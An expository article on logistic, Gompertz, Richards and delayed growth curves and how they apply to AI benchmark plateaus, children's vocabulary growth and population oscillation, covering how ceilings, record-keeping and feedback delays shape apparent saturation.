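# Saturating growth curves and apparent plateaus in the forecasting of AI progress

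## What is a saturating growth curve?

A saturating growth curve describes a quantity that grows fast at first, then more slowly, and then levels off near an upper limit. Plotted against time, it looks like a stretched letter S. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published the best-known version in 1838 as a model of population, and researchers have since fitted it to many other things. Classic examples include the growth of a child's vocabulary and the spread of hybrid corn among Iowa farmers (Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel, 1996, *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*).

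When a measure of AI progress goes flat, forecasters have to decide whether it shows a limit of the technology, a limit of the test, or only a pause. Much of that decision depends on which saturating growth curve they assume, and on what that curve implies long before the measure looks flat.

### From exponential to logistic growth

Exponential growth is growth in proportion to what is already there. With L for the level of the quantity, t for time and r for the growth rate,

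dL/dt = rL

The left side is the rate at which L changes. The solution is L(t) = L₀e^(rt), where L₀ is the starting level. L doubles every 0.69/r units of time, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At r = 0.08 per month, L doubles every 8.7 months indefinitely, because nothing in the equation slows the growth.

Verhulst added a brake. He multiplied the growth by a term that shrinks as L nears a ceiling K, which ecologists call the carrying capacity:

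dL/dt = rL(1 − L/K)

This is the logistic equation. The bracket is the share of the room for growth that is still empty. Far below the ceiling it is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling it is 0.5, so the quantity grows at half its original proportional rate, and at the ceiling growth stops. Crossley and Baker (2026), in *A likelihood-based framework for simultaneously learning both noise and growth dynamics*, give the explicit solution:

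L(t) = K / (1 + (K/L₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

Three numbers fix the whole curve. K sets the height at which it levels off, r sets how steeply it climbs, and L₀ slides it earlier or later. Many authors replace L₀ with the midpoint tₘ, the time at which L reaches K/2. It equals ln(K/L₀ − 1)/r, and the solution then takes a shorter form:

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − tₘ)))

The midpoint is also the inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest (rK/4 per unit of time). The curve is symmetric about this point, so the slowdown mirrors the take-off. Marchetti and colleagues prefer to express r as a duration, the time the curve takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which is ln(81)/r or about 4.4/r. For example, they fitted life expectancy at birth in Norway with a base of 45 years plus a logistic gain that has a ceiling of 39 years, a midpoint in 1930 and a duration of 113 years. This corresponds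 to an r of about 3.9% a year and a final life expectancy of 84 years.

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) says an S-curve is reasonable to expect when something can multiply in a niche of finite size, with competition for a limited resource. He also accepts a close fit as some evidence, though weaker, if the data already follow a large section of the curve. It is doubtful that AI data meet the first condition, because a test score does not multiply as bacteria do, and it is often unclear what the limited resource would be. The case for fitting a logistic curve to AI data therefore depends mostly on how closely it fits, which requires a large section of the curve to be visible already.

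### How far a logistic falls below its exponential

Every logistic curve has a matching exponential, the one that it follows ever more closely the further back one goes. It is E(t) = Ke^(r(t − tₘ)). Dividing the logistic solution by it gives

L/E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − tₘ))) = 1 − L/K

So the logistic lies below its exponential by exactly the fraction L/K. The shortfall is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at the inflection point. The table shows this shortfall for a curve with r = 0.08, K = 10 and L₀ = 0.1, which Crossley and Baker use to generate artificial data.

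| Share of ceiling | Time | Logistic | Matching exponential | Shortfall | Proportional growth per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 1% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 30 | 1 | 1.11 | 10% | 7.2% |
| 25% | 44 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 25% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 57 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 75% | 71 | 7.5 | 30 | 75% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 85 | 9 | 90 | 90% | 0.8% |

(If one matches the exponential to the first data point instead of the distant past, the shortfall is (L − L₀)/(K − L₀), which is slightly smaller.)

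For the first 30 units of time, more than halfway to the midpoint, the two curves differ by at most 10%. Real measurements often scatter by more than that. In one of Crossley and Baker's artificial data sets, the readings have a standard deviation of 20% of their true value, so a single reading at a tenth of the ceiling could not reveal the gap.

The matching exponential also reaches K when the logistic reaches K/2, so a forecaster can find the midpoint by extending the early exponential to the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling while keeping the early growth unchanged therefore delays the midpoint by only one doubling time. A forecaster who is wrong about the ceiling by a factor of a thousand is wrong about the midpoint by about ten doubling times, and how long that is in years depends on the growth rate.

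### Curves that allow what the logistic does not

The logistic has a rigid shape: its inflection always falls at half the ceiling. The English actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed a less symmetric law in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age. By the 1920s, as Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, recount, forecasters were applying it to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for cars. As a growth law it reads

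dL/dt = aL ln(K/L), with solution L(t) = K exp(ln(L₀/K)e^(−at))

A Gompertz curve has its inflection at K/e, or 36.8% of the ceiling K, so more of the rise happens while growth is slowing than while it is speeding up. Its proportional growth rate is a ln(K/L), where L is the current level, so the coefficient a is not equivalent to the logistic's r. This rate has no upper bound as L shrinks towards zero, and it falls from the start. The curve has no early exponential phase, and so no matching exponential to fall below. Tjørve and Tjørve complain that a very large number of authors have misread a as the relative growth rate at the inflection. Growth is fastest there, at a/e when measured as a share of the ceiling.

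If growth has just passed its peak speed, the final level will be about twice the present level on a logistic curve and about 2.7 times on a Gompertz curve.

The Richards curve makes the height of the inflection adjustable by means of one extra parameter, ν:

dL/dt = rL(1 − (L/K)^ν)

L(t) = K[1 + ((K/L₀)^ν − 1)e^(−νrt)]^(−1/ν)

The inflection point is at (1 + ν)^(−1/ν) of the ceiling. *A general Richards family growth curve fit in European livestock* uses an equivalent expression to locate the point at which animals grow fastest. Setting ν = 1 gives the logistic curve, and ν = 2 moves the inflection up to 58% of the ceiling. As ν approaches zero, the curve becomes the Gompertz if the rate is divided by ν. A very large ν produces exponential growth that stops abruptly at the ceiling, as *A closer look at parameter identifiability, model selection and handling of censored* (2023) notes for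 models of tumour growth.

Only the logistic falls short of its matching exponential by the fraction L/K. For a Richards curve, the ratio to the matching exponential is (1 − (L/K)^ν)^(1/ν). With ν = 2, the shortfall is only 0.5% at a tenth of the ceiling and 13% at half the ceiling. In the extreme case of a very large ν, there is no shortfall until the growth ends. Perfectly exponential data are therefore compatible with a nearby ceiling, if the approach to it is abrupt enough. It may not be possible to tell from the data which curve applies, because the logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves look much alike in their early stages, as Crossley and Baker point out.

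All of these curves level off once. Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, dealt with systems that pass through two phases of growth, either overlapping or in sequence, by adding two logistics together:

L(t) = K₁/(1 + e^(−r₁(t − t₁))) + K₂/(1 + e^(−r₂(t − t₂)))

Each wave has its own ceiling, rate and midpoint. Marchetti and colleagues fitted the sum to the population of England from 1541 to 1975. Their first wave has a ceiling of 5 million and a midpoint in 1540, and they attribute its limit to medieval technology. The second adds 48 million, with a midpoint in 1892. The fitted population rises by only about 6% between 1650 and 1700, then grows more than fivefold by 1892. Someone fitting a single logistic in 1700 would have had very good reason to put the ceiling near 5 million. The pattern is similar for Japan, where a second wave adds 103 million to a base of 33 million.

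This flexibility requires six parameters instead of three, and more for each further wave. Marchetti and colleagues also fitted four waves to the population of the United States, but admitted that other fits were equally good and that the method could not show what would come next. A sum of logistics can describe a second wave well once it has begun, but cannot predict one beforehand.

A related model keeps the logistic equation but lets the ceiling move. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, replaced the constant K with a K(t) that itself rises along an S-curve, to represent the invention and spread of technologies that raise the limit. They used this model to reanalyse the English and Japanese populations. The two approaches can trace similar paths, but in Meyer's sum the second wave starts small and grows by itself, whereas a rising ceiling lets everything that has already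 grown start growing again as soon as there is room.

### The logit transform

Judging by eye whether points follow an S-curve is hard, whereas judging whether they follow a straight line is fairly easy. The logit transform turns the one task into the other. Take p = L/K, the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, and compute the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

If f is the fraction of its ceiling that a logistic curve has reached at time t, then ln(f/(1 − f)) equals r(t − tₘ), a straight line with slope r that crosses zero at the midpoint tₘ. Technology forecasters call this the Fisher-Pry transform.

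The logit transform stretches both ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 logits, while a rise from 95% to 99% is 1.65. A score that starts at 50% and gains one logit a year reaches 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over the next four years. On a chart of percentages its growth seems to slow, although it is constant in logits.

Computing p requires knowing K. If the true ceiling is 10, as in the table above, but an analyst assumes 12, the slope is 0.075 between a tenth and half of the true ceiling and 0.052 between half and nine tenths, instead of 0.08 throughout. The line bends downwards, mostly in its later part. If the assumed ceiling is too low, the line bends upwards, and the transform cannot be computed once a reading exceeds that ceiling.

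### Inflection, plateau, saturation and oscillation

People discussing flattening charts tend to confuse these four. At an inflection point, absolute growth is at its fastest, and on a logistic curve the quantity still has half of its final level to gain. Reports that growth has "started to slow" may mean only that the quantity has reached this point.

Whether a logistic curve has an inflection point also depends on the scale of the chart. On a logarithmic axis, the curve's slope is r(1 − L/K), which declines throughout, so the curve keeps flattening and has no inflection point. A claim that a series has passed its inflection point is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it refers to the quantity or its logarithm.

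A plateau is a flat stretch in the data, whatever its cause and however long it lasts. Saturation is an explanation of a plateau. It means that growth has stopped because the quantity has reached its ceiling, and that growth will not resume while present conditions last. One can observe a plateau directly but has to infer saturation, and the inference can be wrong, as it would have been in England in 1700. A transient plateau is one after which growth resumes.

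In an oscillation, the quantity overshoots its ceiling, falls back below it, and may swing several times before it settles. The logistic equation cannot produce this when L starts below the ceiling, because growth stays positive while L is below K and falls to zero as L approaches K. An overshoot requires another mechanism, such as a delay between L nearing K and growth slowing.

### Three kinds of AI data

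A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of problems that an AI model solves. It cannot exceed 100%, so it is well suited to a logit transform. But that limit is a measurement ceiling, the highest score the benchmark can record however capable the model is. If a model family's scores stay at 98%, the models may have stopped improving or may still be improving every month.

Other measures have no fixed upper limit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a capability index that gives each model one score. Both measures can still have a measurement ceiling in practice, because the tasks behind them are limited in length and difficulty.

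Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an input. If it stops growing, ability may still keep rising through better methods.

Charts of all these quantities often show only the record, the best value up to each date. This running maximum can rise or stay flat but never fall. If successive models score 40, 52, 49, 47 and 55, the record series is 40, 52, 52, 52, 55, so two declines appear as a flat line. An oscillation disappears in the same way. If a quantity overshoots to 115, drops to 92 and then settles at 100, its record stays at 115, which looks like saturation at a level 15% too high.

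Chance alone can also make a series of record scores look like a saturating curve. Suppose models' scores vary randomly around a fixed average, with no underlying progress. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the first ten will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the first hundred about 2.5. The tenth model has a one in ten chance of setting a new record, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. The record therefore rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly, even though the models' underlying ability has neither grown nor reached a ceiling.

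## How are growth curves fitted to a child's developing skills?

Children learn new words slowly at first, then quickly, then more slowly again, and nobody can see in advance where the growth will stop. In *A Dynamic Systems Model of Cognitive and Language Growth* (1991), Paul van Geert, a developmental psychologist at the University of Groningen, argued that a single equation from ecology, the logistic equation, could describe this and many other kinds of mental growth. He treated each skill as a species that competes with others for limited resources, such as time, attention and help from adults.

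### What a ceiling means for a vocabulary

The growth level, L, is how much of a skill the child has now. For vocabulary, it is the number of words the child knows. For a rule of grammar, it may be the percentage of sentences in which the child applies the rule correctly. L cannot start at zero, because growth multiplies what is already there. The model therefore describes how a vocabulary grows after the first word, and the first word needs another explanation, such as imitation.

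The carrying capacity, K, is the highest level that present resources can sustain. Van Geert explains it with a sealed cage of flies that receives fixed amounts of food, water and oxygen. The largest number of flies the cage can support sums up all these supplies in the same unit as the population itself. Likewise, K for a vocabulary is a number of words. His examples are 350 for a bright child in the one-word stage and 50,000 over a lifetime in a literate culture. Van Geert's later chapter, *The development of attachment and attachment-related competences*, calls such a number a "concatenated dimension" and treats the growth rate r in the same way, as a stand-in for memory, speed of thought and other influences on how fast a child learns.

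This works because the equation requires only the level at which growth would stop, and plenty of one resource can offset a shortage of another. But K does not show which resource is scarce, so it cannot be used to predict what extra help would achieve. K is also hard to measure independently of the growth it is supposed to explain. One could leave the flies alone until their number settled, but a child's circumstances keep changing. Van Geert accepts that K changes. For example, young children do not learn abstract words however often adults explain them, but that limit rises as their understanding improves.

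The difference K − L is the unutilized capacity, or the number of words the child can still learn. Van Geert gives several reasons why learning might slow as this number shrinks. A child who knows more words meets fewer unknown ones, children tend to learn the easiest words first, and adults may help less as the child improves.

The same equation can include forgetting. If the rate of forgetting, m, takes effect in proportion to L/K, the curve keeps its shape but levels off at Kr/(r + m). When m is a quarter of r, the ceiling is 20% lower. A fitted ceiling therefore cannot show whether a child has run out of learnable words or is forgetting old ones as fast as she learns new ones.

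### Keren's first 335 words

Van Geert's main example is a weekly vocabulary record that the language researcher Esther Dromi kept for Keren, a girl learning Hebrew, between the ages of 10 and 17 months. Keren had one word in week 1, 227 in week 27 and 335 in week 32. These counts are cumulative, so they cannot fall and could not show forgetting or an overshoot.

He began with an exponential curve. The counts for weeks 1 and 27 give a growth rate of about 0.2 a week, or a doubling every three and a half weeks. The curve fits the record closely until about week 27, when Keren's learning slowed and she began to combine words into sentences. Exponential growth could not have lasted much longer anyway, because by the 16th month of learning Keren would have had to learn 17 new words a minute, day and night.

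Some of this agreement comes from the method. The exponential is constructed to pass through the counts for weeks 1 and 27, and the scale of van Geert's chart runs to 800 words, which makes small counts hard to tell apart. In week 12, Keren had about 25 words, while the exponential gives only about 10.

Next he tried the ordinary logistic curve, with K set at 350. To reach 335 words in week 32, the curve needs an r of about 0.28 a week, which makes it climb much too early. It passes 175 words around week 21, when the exponential is at about 65. The logit transform shows the same mismatch. A logistic curve has a constant slope on the logit scale, but with a ceiling of 350, Keren's counts rise by 0.25 logits a week between weeks 1 and 27 and by 0.50 a week between weeks 27 and 32.

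Van Geert's remedy was a feedback delay, f, the time it takes for a change in the room left for growth to affect growth itself. The equation then moves in steps of length f:

L(t + f) = L(t)[1 + r(1 − L(t)/K)]

Here r is the growth rate per step. The result is still a smooth S-curve while r stays below 1. A two-week delay with r = 0.71 fit better than a one-week delay. Van Geert adds that Keren also spent an average of two weeks using a new word for only some of the things it names.

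He got an even closer fit by splitting the record into two steps. In the first, Keren's vocabulary levels off at about 25 words around week 12. In the second, it grows from 25 words to about 350, with a one-week delay and r = 0.35. The second curve takes nearly ten weeks to climb from 25 words to Keren's 227 words at week 27, so growth would have resumed around week 17, after a plateau of about five weeks. Anyone who took that plateau for saturation would have put the ceiling too low by a factor of 14.

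The two steps have some independent support. Dromi found that Keren at first extended new words to other objects unpredictably, and later extended them much as adults do. However, the two patterns became clearly distinct only around week 19, seven weeks after the point where van Geert divides the record. Van Geert suggests that the change took time to show in Keren's speech, or that the two stages overlapped.

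### Why the delay improved the fit

The delayed equation gives a less symmetric curve than the ordinary logistic. With r = 0.71, a small vocabulary grows by 71% every two weeks, which is equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.27 a week. Near the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks by 71% every two weeks, which is equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.62 a week. The curve therefore levels off more abruptly than it takes off, as Keren's record does.

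| Curve | Settings | Weekly rate far below the ceiling | Weekly rate at which the gap closes near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r = 0.2 | 0.20 | no ceiling |
| Logistic, no delay | K = 350, r = 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Logistic, two-week delay | K = 350, r = 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Second step only, one-week delay | K = 350, r = 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Other curves can do this without a delay. For example, a Richards curve with ν of about 2.3 has the same two rates as the two-week version. So the better fit is evidence that Keren's growth stopped more abruptly than a logistic with a ceiling of 350 allows, but only weak evidence that a delay caused this.

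Even the abruptness depends on the ceiling. Van Geert chose 350 after seeing the whole record, because it lay just above the last count. With a ceiling of about 420, the counts for weeks 1, 27 and 32 all lie on one ordinary logistic curve with r = 0.24, and no delay is necessary. This fit is weak evidence for 420, since a curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass through three points, but it shows that the case for the delay depends heavily on a ceiling chosen by eye. Van Geert also thought the final flattening was very probably temporary, which would make 350 the ceiling of only one stage.

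Van Geert also chose the delay for its fit. Weekly data made it easy to compare delays of one and two weeks, and he says that two weeks need not be the best value. The fit also depends on the starting point. A two-week curve that starts from one word in week 1 reaches about 316 words in week 27, far above Keren's 227. It comes close to her last counts only if it starts from one word around week 5. Splitting the record in two adds a second starting level, ceiling and rate. More adjustable numbers almost always bring a curve closer to the data it was fitted to, and van Geert reports neither error estimates nor any allowance for the extra numbers. A fairer test would have been to set all of them using Keren's first weeks and predict the rest, or to try them on another child. He says that Keren's rates and delays are not general parameters of vocabulary growth.

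### Learning that depends only on what is missing

Some learning has no slow start. Klausmeier and Allen followed schoolchildren over several years as they learned to solve problems about concepts such as "noun". Most of their curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, without the lower half of an S. Van Geert fitted one of them closely with what he calls restricted growth:

dL/dt = r(K − L), with solution L(t) = K − (K − L₀)e^(−rt)

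In this equation, growth depends only on how much the child still has to learn, and existing knowledge does not speed it up. With K set at 1 and r at 0.28 a year, the child closes about a quarter of the remaining gap each year, and half of it in two and a half years. Van Geert interprets this to mean that children learn these concepts from their errors, which become rarer as they improve.

A restricted growth curve is steepest at the start and has no inflection point, so a falling rate of improvement does not show that a skill is past the middle of an S-curve. A logistic curve with the same ceiling can look similar in its upper part, because the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks exponentially in both. Telling them apart requires early data, which a study may lack if it begins when the children already have some of the skill.

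### Skills that compete and support each other

So far K has absorbed everything else that goes on in the child's mind. Later in the paper, van Geert lets skills, which he calls "growers", act on one another directly. For two competing ways of solving the same kind of problem, A and B, the equation for A becomes

L_A(t + f) = L_A(t)[1 + r_A − cL_B(t) − r_A L_A(t)/K_A]

where c is the strength of the competition from B. A now stops growing at K_A(1 − cL_B/r_A), so a strong rival lowers A's effective ceiling. In one simulation the two are almost equal, with growth rates of 0.05, ceilings of 1, and competition strengths of 0.1 and 0.099. Both climb to about a third of their ceilings and stall. Then the one that suffers slightly less from the competition rises towards its full ceiling and the other disappears. The winner's record contains a transient plateau, and its end depends on the decline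 of the rival, which the winner's own record does not include.

Competition for attention can produce several such steps. Van Geert models a child whose attention shifts between learning words and grammar, so that one pauses while the other rises. Strong competition makes the steps more frequent and irregular, while weak competition leaves two smooth curves. He used this model to imitate Corrigan's records of three children between 10 and 27 months, whose vocabularies grew in spurts and slowdowns. The simulation has a vocabulary ceiling of 5,000 words. A child with a few hundred words is far below it, and the slowdowns come from the shifts in attention.

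Growth in a skill can also raise the skill's own ceiling. Parents often offer harder words and games as a child makes progress, so a rise in L raises K, which lets L rise further. Van Geert calls this bootstrapping. If the parents respond too weakly, L catches up with K, progress slows, and the parents then raise K even more slowly. L and K can both get stuck well below the level the child could reach with better help. This meets the definition of saturation because growth has stopped at a ceiling, but the ceiling is partly a result of the earlier slowdown.

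Raising a ceiling matters most for a skill that is already near it. In the logistic equation, doubling the ceiling K raises the proportional growth of a skill at 10% of its ceiling only from 0.90r to 0.95r, but raises that of a skill at 95% more than tenfold, from 0.05r to 0.525r. A spurt after a plateau may therefore come from a change in the child's surroundings that raises the ceiling, without any change in how well the child learns.

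A slowly rising ceiling can hide an S-curve. Fischer and Pipp found that children's arithmetic scores rose in an S-shaped spurt when the children had practice and support, but slowly and almost in a straight line when they worked unaided. Van Geert suggests that support for the unaided skill grows slowly, and that the skill stays just below the level this support allows. If he is right, the nearly straight line shows how the ceiling rose more than how the children learned.

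These models explain how plateaus can arise, but they are so flexible that a good fit is only weak evidence for them. The simulation of Corrigan's three children needs at least eight starting values and constants. Van Geert concedes that the real work of testing such models and finding psychological interpretations for them was still to be done.

### Fitting many children

Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, objected to judging growth curves by eye, citing the graph of Keren's vocabulary as an example. They also listed van Geert among the researchers who had assumed that children go through an observable spurt in word learning. They tested this assumption with longitudinal records of 38 children, comparing each child's rate of word learning with vocabulary size. A logistic curve for the rate represented a spurt, in which a slow stage gives way to a faster one.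 The alternative was a quadratic curve, which can speed up or slow down but has no such transition. Both curves have three adjustable numbers, so neither was more flexible. By likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each curve makes the data, the logistic curve fit better for only five of the children.

This is evidence against two distinct stages as the normal course of development, though it leaves open whether Keren had them. It is not evidence against Verhulst's equation, because the logistic here describes the rate of learning, not the size of the vocabulary. In Verhulst's equation the rate is rL − (r/K)L², which is quadratic in L, so many of the 33 other children could in principle have been following it. But the coefficient of the squared term in a quadratic can also be positive. It is positive in the example that Ganger and Brent use to illustrate their method, based on one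 child's slightly modified data. Such a curve eventually grows faster than an exponential and shows no sign of a ceiling.

Researchers disagree about whether vocabulary spurts are rare. In *Interrelations between Phonological and Lexico-Semantic Development*, Elsen cites Mervis and Bertrand and writes that the spurt probably occurs in all children. According to Ganger and Brent, Mervis and Bertrand counted a spurt as starting once a child learned ten new words within 14 days. A child whose learning speeds up gradually will also pass that threshold, so their finding does not show that there are two stages.

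*Modelling Vocabulary Growth from Birth to Young Adulthood* (Moore and ten Bosch, 2009) fitted curves to norms from 1,789 American children, whose vocabularies had been checked against fixed lists of 384 words for infants and 652 for toddlers. As children came to know most of the words on a list, their scores levelled off while their vocabularies kept growing. The length of the list was a measurement ceiling, so Moore and ten Bosch set K, the upper limit of the curve, to that length.

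Logistic and Gompertz curves fitted these early data about equally well, but they diverged when Moore and ten Bosch extended both to adulthood with a ceiling of 40,000 words. The logistic curve reached 40,000 by age five, when an average child knew about 14,000 words according to estimates they had taken from earlier research. The Gompertz curve came much closer to that estimate. It grew fastest at around age five, by about 700 words a month, which is consistent with its shape because a Gompertz curve grows fastest at 36.8% of its ceiling, here about 14,700 words. The comparison favours the Gompertz curve, but Moore and ten Bosch assumed the ceiling for both. The curves also describe how many words a given share of children knew at each age, so they can smooth out steps that appear in individual children's records.

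In *Structured latent growth curves for twin data*, Neale and McArdle write the logistic, Gompertz and exponential curves in terms of a starting value, a rate and a final level, and let all three vary from person to person. Applied to children's vocabularies, such a model could estimate how widely final levels differ and whether fast learners also have higher ones, neither of which can be estimated from Keren's record alone.

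Van Geert doubted that better measurement would make individual children predictable. In *Essential unpredictability* (1990), he argued that parameter differences far too small for psychologists to measure can change the results of logistic growth models. He concluded that a theory of development should describe the range of courses that individual children could take, and that there are limits to how far ahead anyone can predict a single child's course. *Dynamic systems methods in the study of language acquisition*, a 2010 chapter, accordingly recommends comparing the qualitative properties of simulated and real data, and looking for changes in how much a child's performance fluctuates.

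## Does fast growth make a quantity oscillate around its ceiling?

Van Geert's delayed growth equation produces a smooth S-curve only when its growth rate per step is below 1. At higher rates the quantity rises past the ceiling and falls back, and at still higher rates it never settles. A forecaster might conclude that anything that grows fast enough will overshoot, and that a flat stretch after rapid growth may be part of an oscillation.

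Fast growth makes a quantity oscillate around its ceiling only if there is also a delay or the growth happens in separate steps. Whether it oscillates then depends on how much the quantity can grow within one delay or one step.

### Speed without delay

An ordinary logistic curve that starts below its ceiling cannot overshoot it, however large the growth rate r is. *Biological Populations Obeying Difference Equations* (May, 1975) notes that the ceiling is stable for every positive r.

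The growth rate only sets the clock. If one measures time in units of 1/r, by writing s = rt, the logistic equation becomes

dL/ds = L(1 − L/K)

and r has disappeared. A logistic curve with r = 10 is the curve with r = 1 played ten times as fast, and playing a film faster does not change what happens in it. Gompertz, Richards and restricted growth curves cannot overshoot a fixed ceiling either, because in all of them growth depends only on the present level and is zero at K. The quantity can still end up above its ceiling if the ceiling falls, but then it is the ceiling that has moved.

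With a feedback delay f, changing the units of time no longer removes the growth rate r from the problem, because the product rf is the same in any units. Whether the quantity oscillates depends on this product.

### Growth in steps

May was interested in populations such as periodical cicadas, whose generations do not overlap. For these, the size of one generation determines the size of the next. One of his equations is the one van Geert later used. With L′ for the level one step later, it reads

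L′ = L(1 + r(1 − L/K))

To see what happens near the ceiling, write L = K + x, where x is a small gap. Substituting this gives

L′ = (K + x)(1 − rx/K) = K + (1 − r)x − rx²/K

When the gap is small, the x² term is negligible, so each step multiplies the gap by 1 − r. If r is between 0 and 1, this multiplier is positive and the gap shrinks without changing sign. If r is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the quantity follows a damped oscillation, landing alternately above and below the ceiling by less each time. If r is above 2, the gap grows until the x² term limits it.

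May found that when r is between 2 and 2.449, the quantity ends up alternating between two levels. It cycles through four levels up to 2.544, and through 8, 16 and so on up to 2.570. Above 2.570 the sequence is chaotic, meaning it may never repeat and depends heavily on where it started. A small quantity grows by a factor of 1 + r per step, so it overshoots its ceiling if it can more than double in one step, keeps cycling if it can more than triple, and becomes chaotic at a factor of about 3.6.

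The table follows the equation for ten steps, with a ceiling of 100 and a starting level of 10.

| Step | r = 0.5 | r = 1.8 | r = 2.3 | r = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 26.2 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 103.8 | 116.9 | 101.7 |
| 4 | 39.2 | 96.7 | 71.4 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 51.1 | 102.5 | 118.4 | 105.2 |
| 6 | 63.6 | 97.9 | 68.4 | 89.8 |
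| 7 | 75.2 | 101.6 | 118.1 | 115.4 |
| 8 | 84.5 | 98.7 | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 91.0 | 101.0 | 118.2 | 128.8 |
| 10 | 95.1 | 99.2 | 68.7 | 25.0 |

With r = 1.8, the quantity passes the ceiling at the third step and then differs from it by +3.8, −3.3, +2.5 and −2.1. On average, each difference is about 0.8 times the size of the one before, consistent with the multiplier of −0.8. A quantity that rises from below cannot exceed K(1 + r)²/(4r), which is 9% above the ceiling at r = 1.8 and 12.5% above it at r = 2. A measurement error of 10% could easily hide a damped oscillation of this size.

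With r = 2.3, the quantity eventually alternates between about 118 and 69. These values average 93, so a forecaster who took the average as the ceiling would estimate it too low.

The last column is the hardest case for anyone trying to identify a plateau. At steps 2 to 4, the quantity stays within about 3% of its ceiling and seems to have saturated. But its distance from the ceiling grows by a factor of about 1.8 per step, and by step 10 the quantity has fallen to a quarter of the ceiling. If it starts at 10.1 instead of 10, it is at 59 at step 10.

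May points out that this equation makes the next level negative if L ever exceeds K(1 + r)/r. He preferred L′ = L exp(r(1 − L/K)), which always stays positive. The multiplier at the ceiling is again 1 − r, so the thresholds are still r = 1 and r = 2, while chaos begins at r = 2.692. The overshoots are larger, however, and with r = 1.8 the quantity can exceed its ceiling by 24%. The choice of equation therefore affects the size of the swings more than the value of r at which oscillation begins.

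A longer lag lowers the thresholds considerably. *Some comments on chaos and fractals* (1990) discusses a logistic difference equation for the spread of innovations with an additional lag of one generation. One way to write such a lag is to let the brake depend on the previous level instead of the current one:

L(t + 1) = L(t)[1 + r(1 − L(t − 1)/K)]

With the extra lag, the gap x near the ceiling follows x(t + 1) = x(t) − rx(t − 1). It oscillates if r exceeds 0.25 and never settles if r exceeds 1. Without the extra lag, these thresholds are 1 and 2.

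### Why the choice of equation matters

None of this follows from the mere fact that someone measures a quantity once a year. On an ordinary logistic curve, the ratio of unfilled to filled room, K/L − 1, shrinks by a factor of e^(−rf) over any interval of length f. Solving for the next level gives

L′ = (1 + R)L / (1 + RL/K), where 1 + R = e^(rf)

This is the Beverton-Holt map, introduced in 1957 as a model of fish populations. It produces exactly the points found by sampling a logistic curve at regular intervals. Each step multiplies a small gap to the ceiling by 1/(1 + R), which is positive for any R above zero, so the quantity never overshoots. May reaches the same result from the shape of the map, since a plot of L′ against L keeps rising, whereas the maps that oscillate have a hump.

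Starting at 10 with a ceiling of 100 and R = 1.8, the Beverton-Holt map gives 10, 23.7, 46.6, 70.9, 87.2, 95.0 and 98.2. The r = 1.8 column of the table has the same starting level and ceiling, and the same growth factor of 2.8 per step for very small quantities, but it passes the ceiling by step 3. The difference equation sets growth for a whole step from the distance to the ceiling at the start of that step, whereas in the Beverton-Holt map growth adjusts continuously and only the readings are spaced out.

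Using the difference equation therefore implies a claim about the mechanism, and a forecaster can make that claim by accident. Anyone who calculates logistic growth in a spreadsheet with one row per year, adding rL(1 − L/K) each time, is using the difference equation. At r = 1.8 a year, the spreadsheet values will oscillate around K, although the logistic curve does not.

Many real processes probably fall between discrete and continuous growth. In *Hibernation prevents chaos*, Pötzsche and Rasmussen (2008) start with a chaotic difference equation and add short periods of continuous growth that begin at fixed times. Cycles replace the chaos, their period halves repeatedly, and the quantity finally settles as it would under a differential equation.

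### A delay in continuous growth

Growth can also be continuous and still respond late. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed such a model in 1948, with water fleas in mind. As Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, explains, the size of a flea's clutch depends on how much food there was when the eggs were forming, not when they hatch. By the time the population feels the shortage, many more fleas may have hatched. Hutchinson's equation, the delayed logistic, is

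dL/dt = rL(t)(1 − L(t − f)/K)

Here r is a continuous growth rate, and how much growth slows depends on the quantity's level one delay earlier. After the quantity rises past K, it keeps growing for exactly one more delay, because growth stops only when the level one delay earlier equals K.

The thresholds come from the equation for a small gap x, dx/dt = −rx(t − f). If the gap closes smoothly, as e^(−mt), then m e^(−mf) = r. The left side has a maximum of 1/(ef), at m = 1/f, so the gap can close smoothly only if rf is at most 1/e, or about 0.368. If the gap instead oscillates forever as cos(ωt), the equation holds only if ω = r and ωf = π/2, so rf = π/2, or about 1.571. Each full oscillation then takes 2π/ω, which is four times the delay f.

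Ruan gives the same two thresholds. When rf is above 1/e, every solution oscillates, and when it is above π/2, the ceiling is unstable and lasting cycles appear. In Ruan's simulations with r = 0.15, the quantity settles with a delay of 8 (rf = 1.2) but keeps cycling with a delay of 11 (rf = 1.65). Liz (2014) points out in *Delayed Logistic Population Models Revisited* that the delayed logistic never becomes chaotic, however long the delay. Every solution approaches either a constant level or a regular cycle.

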